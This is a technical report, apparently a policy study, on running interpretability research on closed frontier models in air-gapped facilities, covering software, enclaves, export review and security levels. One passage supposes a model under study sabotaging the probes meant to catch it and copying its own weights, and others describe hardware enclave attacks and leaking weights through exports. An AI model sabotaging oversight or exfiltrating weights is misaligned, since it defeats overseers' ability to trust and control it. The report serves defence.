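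Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, describes what happens when a project does not fix the versions of its libraries. A test would pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday, though nobody had made a relevant change to vLLM. The cause was a new release of FlashInfer, a library that the build had picked up automatically. The project now uses lock files, which give the exact version of every package, including packages that other packages need. A lock file can also serve as the facility's import list:

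1. On a connected machine outside, generate the lock file and download everything on it.
2. Check each file's signature and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
3. Scan the files for malware and known vulnerabilities, and review what has changed since the last approved version.
4. Build the container and test it on the same type of GPU, with the network cable unplugged.
5. Sign the container and carry it in on media used only for imports.
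6. Check the hashes and signatures again inside, then load the files onto the internal mirror.
7. Repeat the tests on the real cluster, and keep the previous version in case of trouble.

Unplugging the cable in step 4 exposes programs that try to download something when they start.

A signature shows where a file came from. For version 0.8.4 of the interpretability library nnsight, PyPI, Python's public package index, verified in November 2026 that the files came from the project's own build system. The record for *vLLM-lens* also identifies the exact version of the source code. Neither record shows that the code is harmless, because someone who took over a project's account could publish a signed malicious version. Malware scanners mainly recognise known threats, so staff should also read the code of small packages. PyTorch and vLLM are too large to read this way, but waiting a few weeks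 before importing a new release gives the public time to find problems.

Vendors do some of the checking. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release Notes* describe a monthly container that comes with security scan results. Even a trusted vendor can still make changes that a facility would want to know about. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07* reports that one update turned on telemetry from the company's communication library by default on Google Cloud machines. This would not affect a facility's own servers, but import reviewers should look for similar changes.

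### Scheduling updates

vLLM's developers release a new version every two weeks and merged 1,918 changes in June 2026 alone. Some releases have serious faults. Luu reports that version 0.20.0, in May, needed two emergency patches within days. It had broken one model on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs when the model was split across several of them, and had made another much slower.

A facility can reasonably update its software every quarter, using a release that has been public for several weeks. New models and urgent security flaws can force an earlier update. New models often need new software. For example, vLLM added support for Hy4 Preview only in version 0.29.0, released in September. As for security, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a related set of containers describe a critical flaw in a bundled web server that could let an attacker run their own code. The air gap keeps outsiders from exploiting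 such a flaw, but a visitor or an AI agent inside the facility still could.

Researchers should stay on the same software version throughout a project, since an update can slightly change a model's activations. Staff following Vector Institute's *Release Guide* download each new container to shared storage and redirect a link to it. If they keep the old container, they can go back by pointing the link back to it.

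### The developer's code or a rewrite

The biggest software decision is whether to run the proprietary model with the developer's own inference code or with a reimplementation in PyTorch or vLLM. The developer's code reproduces the deployed model most closely, but it may depend on the company's internal libraries and storage systems. A reimplementation works with public tools, but writing one requires full knowledge of the architecture.

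| | Developer's own code | Rewrite for open tools |
|---|---|---|
| Work required | Packaging internal libraries to run outside the company | Reimplementing the architecture and converting the weights |
| Match with the deployed model | Close, at the same version and precision | Uncertain until tested |
| Public research tools | Need an adapter | Mostly work |
| New model versions | Arrive with their code | May need further rewriting |
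| Secrecy | Developer can keep parts of the code hidden | Visitors can probably read the architecture |

In the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues wanted to run Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using only layers available in open-source libraries, so that the evaluators could verify what the code did. They judged that replacing Google's proprietary components was too large an engineering task for the project, and AVERI, the organisation running the evaluation, accepted code it could not fully inspect.

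The model ran on a single 80 GB GPU, and Google's own staff were on the team. A permanent facility could use a rewrite for many projects, so the pilot does not rule one out. But the facility can't assume that a developer will write one on request, especially since Charnock and colleagues warn that external access may strain a developer's internal capacity.

A third option is to keep the original code and add hooks, the points where a tool can read or change a value. The interpretability library TransformerLens recently switched to this approach. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that earlier versions reimplemented every model in one common design, so research code written for one model worked on all of them. But supporting each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Version 3.0 keeps the original implementation and needs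 only an adapter for each architecture. It supports 48 architectures, while version 2.0 started with about two dozen model families.

A facility can do the same if the developer's code uses PyTorch. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents hooks that take two lines of code each and can go anywhere in a PyTorch model. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that eight kinds of hook location were enough for all of them. The access agreement could list those eight. A rewrite then makes sense only if the developer's code can't leave the company or doesn't use PyTorch.

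### Checking that a rewrite gives the same outputs

The developer should supply a reference set made with its own software. For each of about a thousand texts, the set would contain the token numbers, the activations after every layer for one token, the experts chosen and the final logits. For a model with Kimi K3's width and depth, the activations take about 1.3 GB. The check then goes from simple comparisons to broad ones:

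1. Confirm that both versions turn the text into identical token numbers.
2. Build a miniature of the model, with the same design but few layers, and run it in both versions at 32-bit precision. The first layer where the activations clearly differ contains the error.
3. Run the full model, one text at a time, and compare the next-token probabilities.
4. Count how often the two versions choose the same experts.
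5. Compare scores on capability and safety tests, including some with very long prompts.

A standard measure for step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the rewrite give to token t, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the two agree exactly. In practice they won't, because computers round differently when they add numbers in a different order. The developer should therefore run the original twice, with different batch sizes, and record D between those runs. A rewrite with a similar D is as close as anyone can expect.

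Mixture-of-experts models make small errors worse. Kimi K3 chooses 16 experts for every token in each of 92 layers. If the 16th and 17th highest-scoring experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in a test on Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 at 16-bit precision. It recommends using higher precision and loading the weights without processing them.

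The research tools can change the outputs too. Yu and colleagues tested their hooks on a small Qwen model and found that most left its output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the queries and keys in the attention step changed the output at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit. A hook forces the GPU to write out a rounded value that it would otherwise keep at higher precision, so researchers should repeat the comparison with their tools switched on.

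Other users' requests can also affect a result, because the order in which numbers are added depends on what else is in the batch. vLLM has a mode that prevents this. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring activations, reports that the mode was available for Qwen3-4B but not for Gemma-3-4B.

Even a correct copy of the weights can score differently in different software. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) compares five inference programs using the same hardware, precision and test procedure. One of them, Ollama, first converts the weights to its own format, so its results also reflect that conversion. A facility should control the same factors when it compares a rewrite with the original, or it won't know what caused a difference.

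### Models built for other chips

Google trains and runs Gemini mainly on its own chips, called TPUs, and other developers use Amazon's Trainium or AMD's GPUs. If the proprietary model was built for such chips, the facility can install the same hardware or have the model adapted for Nvidia GPUs.

Installing the same chips as the developer keeps the developer's code usable but rules out many research tools. The software by Yu and colleagues is partly written in CUDA, and Ko and colleagues rely on CUDA features for speed. Software support for other chips can also lag. According to AWS's documentation, Amazon's plug-in for running vLLM on its chips requires vLLM 0.16.0, which is 13 versions behind September's release. AMD GPUs are easier to use because vLLM's developers publish containers for them and test several large models on them every night.

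Adapting the model for Nvidia GPUs lets researchers use the usual tools but requires new low-level code, especially for attention. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains that vLLM puts attention in a separate component because attention is complex and critical to speed, and that many versions of this component depend on outside libraries. A model with an unusual attention design may need its own version.

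The developer may already have adapted its model to run on other chips. The Gemini pilot used an Nvidia H100, so Google had software that could run at least a small Gemini model on Nvidia hardware. The facility should ask about this before buying chips. It should also ask for reference outputs recorded on the original chips, since an adapted version has to match them.

### Choosing interpretability tools

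The libraries differ most in how much of the model they can reach and which versions of other software they need.

| Tool | What researchers can do | Limits on versions or size | Upkeep offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | Read or change any value in a PyTorch model, and take gradients | Its vLLM mode needs compatible vLLM and Triton versions | Small package, but retest with each vLLM update |
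| National Deep Inference Fabric | Run nnsight code on a shared copy of a large model | Public service is online; an internal copy needs its own servers | Highest, because staff run a whole service |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | Use the same code on 48 architectures | No built-in way to spread a model over several GPUs at its April release | One adapter per new architecture |
| vLLM-Lens | Read and steer the residual stream, including on several nodes | Other hook points require editing its code | Small code base; retest with each vLLM update |
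| IBM's vLLM Hook | Capture activations, queries and keys, and steer | Needs a newer internal component of vLLM, the V2 model runner | One settings file per model and task |

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded US service that lets researchers run experiments on large models they could not host themselves. They write an experiment with nnsight, try it on a small model locally and send the same code to the service. NDIF presents this as a way to study a model without holding its weights, which an isolated facility also needs. Researchers inside the facility could not reach the public service, but NDIF's server code is open, so the facility could probably run its own copy.

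nnsight is the best choice for exploratory work, because researchers can write ordinary Python against any part of the model. For routine probing and steering on a shared copy, a vLLM plug-in is faster. vLLM-Lens should cover most of that work, since seven of the ten representative methods in Blum and colleagues' survey act just after a layer's feed-forward step. TransformerLens is most useful outside, on small stand-ins. Manifund, a site that funds research projects, describes its redesign as a step towards interpretability research in closed environments, but its April release couldn't yet handle models of the size considered here.

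Some tools can't share an installation. *Language Model Security Modules* describes software that won't start without vLLM 0.19 and the older V1 model runner, while IBM's plug-in needs the V2 runner. In January, nnsight pinned Triton, a GPU programming tool, to one version to keep its vLLM mode stable. Staff should keep each tool in its own container, with the versions it needs. The software in *Language Model Security Modules* also can't split a model across GPUs, which rules it out for frontier models.

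### Developing outside and carrying code in

Researchers can do most of their programming before they arrive at the facility, using two kinds of substitute for the proprietary model. They can test whether a method works at all on an open-weight model. To check that their code will run, they can use a mock model, which has the same layer names, array shapes and commands as the proprietary model but contains random weights. In the procedure used by Trask and colleagues, each party could download the other's mock to test its own code, and the real code ran only after both had approved it.

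A mock reveals some of the model's architecture, which the developer may not want to leave the building. If so, the developer can change the number and width of the mock's layers, provided that the researchers' code reads these numbers from a settings file. The researchers can then bring in approved code and change only the settings once they are inside the facility. Ko and colleagues already use settings files to record which layers and attention heads a tool should use.

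Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review slowed their project more than computing did. Suppose ten researchers each bring in 500 new lines of code a week, and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Review then takes 25 hours a week, most of one person's working week. Approving common libraries in advance keeps the workload manageable, because the reviewer reads only the code for the new experiment. Code that researchers write inside the facility needs no import review, though it should still run with limited permissions.

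### AI assistants inside the facility

Developers of research tools increasingly rely on coding agents. Larson is building a tool in which Claude drafts adapters for new architectures. At vLLM, an agent investigates new test failures each night, and about 70% of the time it correctly identifies the failure and the change that caused it. Researchers used to this help would be much slower without it, especially in an unfamiliar codebase with no web search.

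The best coding models are closed, and an isolated facility can't reach them, so it needs an open-weight assistant. Open-weight models were slightly behind closed ones in general ability in the October scores given earlier. The gap may be larger on long programming tasks, so a facility should test models on such tasks with its own tools before choosing one.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open model, would need two more H200 nodes. Qwen 3.8 27B is cheaper to run and scored almost as well. It needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits, so it fits on one GPU.

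Memory needs also grow with the number of simultaneous users. Ten researchers running three agents each, with 100,000 tokens of text per agent, would need about 980 GB of cache if the model stored as much per token as Llama 3.3 70B. Two nodes running Kimi K3.1 Pro have about 850 GB left over, but its predecessor's design stores much less per token than Llama, so 30 agents would probably fit. Moving idle sessions to ordinary server memory also frees GPU memory. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a DeepSeek deployment for agents on eight GPUs that sets aside 550 GB of server memory for this purpose, enough for 16 more 100,000-token sessions at Llama's rate.

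A reasonable plan is to run a mid-sized assistant on one node, or the strongest open model on two, and to replace the model at each quarterly update. Agents also need documentation on site. nnsight provides up-to-date instructions for them as downloadable add-ons, an online service or plain text files. The text files are the easiest to bring into the facility.

The model under study is a poor choice of coding assistant, even if it is the best programmer available and already in memory, because it would be writing and debugging the tests meant to catch it. A model that was hiding something could weaken a probe or leave out revealing examples, and the damage would look like an ordinary bug. The UK AI Security Institute's case study tested models for this kind of sabotage. Even an honest model could introduce its own blind spots into the experiment, for instance when it labels its own features.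 An agent that can run commands close to where its weights are stored is also a security risk, since it might find a way to copy them.

Work that produces evidence should therefore go to a model from a different developer. The model under study can help with tasks that a person can check completely, such as drawing a chart. Any assistant could make mistakes or misbehave, so the facility should log the assistant's commands and block its access to the weight files.

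### Common failures and the staff to fix them

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too old for the container | The program reports that it can't use the GPU | Check the minimum driver version before import |
| Hidden download | The program hangs, then reports a network error | Add the file to the mirror and point the program to it |
| Incompatible libraries | The program crashes on starting or loading a model | Use the last working lock file |
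| Fault in splitting the model | A small model works on one GPU, but a large one fails on several | Test at full size before an update goes live |
| Numerical error | Answers look normal but test scores fall | Compare with the reference set |
| Hook in the wrong place | A probe does no better than chance, or steering has no effect | Compare captured activations with the reference set |
| Slow attention code | Results are correct but take much longer | Time a standard job after every update |

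Incompatibilities between libraries can last for months. In March 2026, the *vLLM Integration Guide* for Forgather, a model-training toolkit, reported that Forgather's vLLM support had stopped working because the toolkit had moved to a version of Hugging Face's Transformers library that vLLM did not yet support. Numerical errors are harder to notice because the server keeps running normally. vLLM's developers look for them by running mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tests on selected models every night.

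A facility with 10 to 20 visiting researchers probably needs about seven technical staff. Two systems engineers would look after the hardware, drivers and containers. Two reviewers would check imports and researchers' code. Two research engineers would maintain the interpretability and training tools and help visitors use them. The seventh, an engineer from the model's developer who knows its code, would work full time at first and be on call later. With two people in each of the other roles, one absence wouldn't stop the work. Rewriting the model might require two or three more engineers for several months.

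The facility can't rely on outside projects to fix problems on its schedule. vLLM has contributors from more than a dozen organisations, but TransformerLens depends heavily on one lead maintainer, and a new person took over that role in February 2026. Outside maintainers also can't log in to inspect a fault, and staff would need export review before sending out an error report. The research engineers should therefore know these libraries well enough to repair them.

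## Hardware encryption, and what may leave the facility

A hardware enclave can add to the protection of a guarded site, though it slows computation. It can't detect whether the results that researchers take out contain secrets, so the facility also needs to review those results before they leave.

### How a hardware enclave works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As Trask and colleagues explain, anyone can use this certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. No software can read this key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

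Attestation is the process of proving which software an enclave is running. It has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
2. The processor signs a report containing the hashes, a random number from the user and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number shows that the report is new.
3. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect.
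4. If everything matches, the user sends the weights or test questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.

A hash is useful only if the user knows which file it belongs to. For software, Trask and colleagues recommend publishing source code that anyone can compile into an identical file. Weights need a different solution. Attestation can show that the weights haven't changed since the developer supplied them, but not that customers use the same weights. To show that, the developer's public service would have to attest to the same hash.

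NVIDIA's GPUs have their own signing key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's. In confidential computing mode, the processors encrypt data passing between the CPU and the GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted because the design treats it as part of the chip. Traffic between GPUs is also unencrypted on Hopper chips, including the H200, but is encrypted on the newer Blackwell chips.

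Intel and AMD keep their lowest-level firmware secret, so outsiders have to trust it without inspecting it. If a manufacturer's certification keys leaked, whoever obtained them could certify fake chips as genuine. Some AI chips also lack support for confidential computing. Google's TPUs did not support it as of October 2025, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1.

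### What encryption costs

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested whether interpretability tools could run on a large model inside a hardware enclave. It used vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on one node of eight H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported the results for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). Encryption added 6.7% to the running time in normal serving and 33.4% with the interpretability hooks attached.

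The difference arises mainly because vLLM-Lens turns off vLLM's recording of GPU operations (described earlier) to run the researcher's code. Without the recording, the CPU has to send every instruction separately over the encrypted link.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also give a set of timings that seem to come from a second, unnamed model:

| Software | Without encryption | With encryption | Added time |
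|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM, recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens, recording off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning recording off accounts for most of the effect even when no hooks are attached. (The two put the overhead for GLM-5.1 at 33–38%, but they label only the 33.4% figure as a GLM result.)

The percentages do not include a larger slowdown from vLLM-Lens itself, which took 3.5 times as long as normal serving in this test even without encryption. The UK AI Security Institute's own benchmark showed only about a 20% slowdown, probably because it generated 1,000 answers and so gave the GPU more work per instruction. Keeping the recording for every layer that has no hook would reduce the slowdown, and tools such as OrigaMI, which build their code into the recording, should avoid most of it.

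Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost of each instruction. On a single B200, a Blackwell GPU, encryption raised it from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. This gives a simple estimate:

added time per step ≈ instructions sent × 12 microseconds

In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step, encryption increased the time per step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When the program put the whole step in one recording, encryption increased the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. The GPU's arithmetic took almost no extra time.

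Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced serving speed by about 1–3% with well-tuned software, and NVIDIA reports a loss of 1.0–7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model. A research facility will probably lose more, because most of the fast interpretability plug-ins are for vLLM, whereas NVIDIA has tuned other serving programs for encryption. When Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 with unmodified vLLM on eight Blackwell GPUs, encryption increased the delay between tokens by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 long ones. Researchers should therefore send their requests in large batches.

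Encryption slows training too. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% at 16-bit precision. Verma and Drean, using different models and software, found that throughput fell by 18–21% in full fine-tuning and 30–32% with LoRA. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. If throughput fell by 30%, the 12-hour LoRA run on Kimi K3 mentioned earlier would take about 17 hours.

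Encrypted mode also rules out detailed GPU profiling, which NVIDIA disables because the measurements could leak protected data. To find out why code is slow, engineers would have to turn encryption off and run a stand-in model.

### Models that need several nodes

Encryption is harder to use for the largest models. NVIDIA's current multi-GPU mode covers up to eight GPUs, while Kimi K3 needs two eight-GPU H200 nodes even at 4 bits. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that encrypted mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across to the other node's CPU, and then to that node's GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay.

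The delay should be smallest with pipeline parallelism, which sends little data between nodes. Expert parallelism would be much slower, since tokens would cross the network in almost every layer.

Newer hardware may solve much of the problem. NVIDIA says the protected mode of its Vera Rubin NVL72 covers a full rack of 72 GPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every link among its GPUs and CPUs. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as an H200, a rack would have about 10 TB, enough to run Kimi K3 at 16 bits. Full fine-tuning would still need several racks. Until a guarded site has such hardware, it could leave the cables between nodes unencrypted and rely on physical security to protect them.

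### What the double-blind pilots protected

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, ran the first trial of a double-blind test using nothing secret, only GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The two sides coordinated through PySyft, software developed by the non-profit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial showed which security features were still missing.

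In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that year's pilots, which protected real secrets, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 with prompts that no model had processed before, about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The enclave hid both the prompts and the model's answers from Google.

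Both sides can also have code they want to keep secret. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google's proprietary components prevented a complete check of this kind. Google also ran the service that verified the attestation reports, so AVERI had to trust the company more than the basic design requires.

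The pilots gave no access to activations or gradients. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, proposes an architecture that would provide this access by combining a hardware enclave, a standard interface that lets evaluators take measurements without seeing the weights, and controls on what leaves. Pour Demain's version of the interface would let evaluators capture activations, steer the model, see which experts it uses and compute gradients with respect to its inputs. The paper describes the encryption as ready for use, but the evaluator interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

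### Attacks on the hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who can open a server can defeat its hardware enclave with a device built for under $1,000. The device fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

The device records only encrypted data. However, server processors encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way every time, so an attacker can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to steal the key that Intel processors use for attestation:

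1. To sign a report, Intel's software writes a table of numbers to memory. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry.
2. The software works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and those bits determine which table entry it uses next.
3. The attacker recognises the encrypted entry and learns the bits.
4. The full secret number reveals the signing key.

The researchers recovered the key by watching the software sign one report. With it, they could sign false reports for any machine. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer, which let them pass NVIDIA's checks while running a program with no protection.

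A related attack, Battering RAM, makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the weakness behind both attacks requires new hardware. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted them by changing the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that the company does not aim to stop physical attacks of this type.

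Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A facility should therefore check for known attacks on a processor model before buying it, even if the facility trusts its physical security.

Guards and locked racks can keep visitors away from the memory modules, but not the site's owner. So if the developer owns the site, evaluators should not rely on attestation alone to show that they have the right model. Both sides could inspect the servers together, put their own seals on the racks and record the identity of each processor. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar list of processors, so that only those in known secure locations can receive secrets.

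### What the outputs could reveal

Sharing a model with approved people is risky even when nobody attacks the hardware. In February 2023 Meta gave outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure.

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to rate how much each type of access helps an attacker. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but is not the main means, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows the ratings most relevant to export review.

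| Type of access | Model theft | Reconstructing the developer's methods | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

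These ratings cover types of access rather than individual files, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Changing the model is probably less dangerous inside an isolated facility, because staff can delete the altered copy and it never reaches the public. Reading the model's internals stays risky, because researchers need to take the resulting findings out of the facility.

**Token scores.** Even ordinary outputs can expose part of a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, 2024), which Hurel and colleagues cite, was an early demonstration of this through a commercial interface. The attack uses the model's last step, z = W·h, which turns an internal vector h into a score for every token. If h has d numbers, at most d sets of scores can be independent, however many an outsider collects. Counting the independent sets therefore reveals d,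 the model's width. The same data reveal the matrix W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For Kimi K3, a little over 7,168 complete sets would be enough to find the width.

**Activations** can leak more. If a file contains both the input x and the output y of a weight matrix W, each pair gives equations for the weights, y = W·x. One type of matrix in a Kimi K3 expert turns 3,584 numbers into 3,072, so 3,584 independent pairs would determine it almost exactly. At 16 bits, those pairs take only 48 MB. Activations from the residual stream are safer because the steps between layers aren't linear, but a competitor could still train another model to imitate them.

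**Steering vectors and probes.** A vector for one layer of a model like Kimi K3 takes about 14 KB, and its number of entries reveals the model's width. A vector that suppresses refusals would mainly help someone who had stolen the weights or could steer the model through a developer's service.

**Trained dictionaries.** A sparse autoencoder with a million features takes up about 29 GB at 16 bits. Its directions describe the structure of a layer, and its labels may reveal what was in the training data. The file is also large enough that a dishonest visitor could replace its contents with about 2% of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights, and a reviewer would see only a long list of numbers either way.

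**Adapters.** The smaller Kimi K3 adapter described earlier takes about 3 GB. The shapes of its matrices reveal the dimensions of every weight matrix it modifies. If it came from a fine-tuning attack, it could also remove the safeguards from a stolen copy of the model.

Error messages in logs often include layer names and array sizes, and logged running times and memory use give clues to the model's size. Transcripts may contain the dangerous instructions that an evaluator was trying to elicit.

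### What statistical agencies check

Statistical agencies have long let approved researchers analyse confidential records about people and companies in secure settings. Staff check the results before release and commonly remove any table cell based on fewer than a set number of people, often ten, and any total that comes mostly from one company. They also compare new tables with earlier ones, because subtracting one from another may reveal a single person's data.

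An AI facility can use the same approach for scores and charts. An average over thousands of prompts is usually safe to export, while a result from one prompt needs a closer look. The facility should also compare new exports with old ones, since one researcher might take out a grid's inputs in March and another its outputs in June.

Minimum counts don't help protect model weights, however, because an AI facility mainly protects one very large secret, while an agency protects many small ones, any of which could appear in a single table cell. The facility therefore needs to limit the total size of its exports as well. It also has to consider that the model under study may have written some of the text or code in an export, and could have hidden information there.

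### A rule for each output

The safest general rule is to release findings and keep the files behind them inside. The delays below are planning estimates.

| Output | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, charts and statistics | Round the numbers; a reviewer reruns the approved script to produce the file | Same day |
| Written findings | Two reviewers look for architecture details and dangerous instructions | 1–2 working days |
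| Transcripts and logs | Release selected passages as plain text, without timings, memory use or error messages | 2–5 working days |
| Code | Remove settings and layer names; confirm that it still runs on a mock model | 2–3 working days |
| Probes and steering vectors | Release the prompts and method; the vector leaves only if the developer agrees | 1–2 working days for the method, about a week for the vector |
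| Activations | Keep inside; release statistics | Same day for the statistics |
| Trained dictionaries | Keep inside; release the labels and scores that support a finding | About a week |
| Adapters | Keep inside and delete after the project; release test scores | Same day for the scores |

When the reviewer reruns the script, the export contains only what the approved code produces, so it is harder for a visitor to hide data in the file. Rounding removes spare digits that could also hold hidden data.

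The workload is manageable. If ten researchers each submit two documents a week, and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every document, the checks take 20 hours of staff time a week. Adding the 25 hours of incoming code review estimated earlier brings the total to 45 hours, a little over half the working time of the two reviewers in the staffing plan. If researchers can do their analysis inside the facility, most of the delay falls at the end of a project. A team that has to consult outside colleagues after every experiment would lose several days each time.

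The developer should take part in the review because it knows which details are secret, but it also has an interest in blocking embarrassing findings. The access agreement should therefore let the developer object to a document only on the grounds that it reveals protected information, and require the developer to identify the passage. An independent reviewer could settle disputes within a fixed time, such as five working days.

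### RAND's security levels

How strict these controls must be depends on who might try to steal the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
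| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A facility that admits visitors needs at least SL3, because any visitor is a potential insider. Above that minimum, its security should match that of the developer's own data centres. A weaker facility would become the easiest place to steal the model, and extra security would add little because a thief could attack the developer instead.

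The draft SL5 standard described earlier includes a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. If approved results left through a one-way link capped at 1 KB per second, researchers could still send out 86 MB a day, which is ample for text and charts. A million-feature dictionary would take 11 months to send, and Kimi K3's 4-bit weights would take 44 years. But a description of the model's architecture would take only seconds, so reviewers would still have to read what goes out.

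## Whether an isolated facility can do the work, and at what size

Several AI developers already let copies of their closed models run on machines with no internet connection, which shows that a company will move its weights to a guarded site for an important enough customer. In nearly every case, though, the people at the site can only query the model.

### Models already running on isolated machines

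Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The weights were to be installed on a supercomputer called Venado at the laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. By late August Venado was on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that researchers at three weapons laboratories would use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU and a CPU.

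The weights are therefore on a government machine, but both accounts describe staff using the model, not studying it. Staff query it from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Vox also reports that the move to the classified network cut off several research projects that had been running on Venado. A safety facility that shared a machine could cause or suffer the same disruption, so it should have its own machine.

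Google sells isolated deployment as a product. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers install on their own premises. The air-gapped version was already authorised for US government work up to Top Secret. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the system supports confidential computing on its CPUs and GPUs. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that by October 2026 customers of the air-gapped version could get Gemini 3.5 Flash and servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs.

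The cloud company Cirrascale offers Gemini on a single eight-GPU server that Google does not own. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), which relies mainly on an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, reports that the weights are kept only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the encryption, the server shuts down, marks itself as compromised and has to go back to a supplier. New versions of the model arrive over a brief private connection or, for the strictest customers, on a replacement server. The customer can't inspect the weights even when it owns the hardware.

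The Cirrascale server also puts a rough upper limit on the size of at least one closed model. Current eight-GPU Nvidia servers have about 1.1 to 2.1 TB of GPU memory. At 4 bits per weight, the largest could hold about 4 trillion parameters and nothing else. Cirrascale says its customers get the complete model, but VentureBeat names neither the version of Gemini nor the GPU, so a larger version may exist. The planning sizes chosen earlier still look sensible.

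Other models run in clouds built for classified work. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's Claude became available in late 2024 on a platform from the software company Palantir, in a cloud approved up to the Secret level. Anthropic's chief executive says in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that the company was the first frontier developer to deploy models on US classified networks and at the National Laboratories. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions it makes only for those customers.

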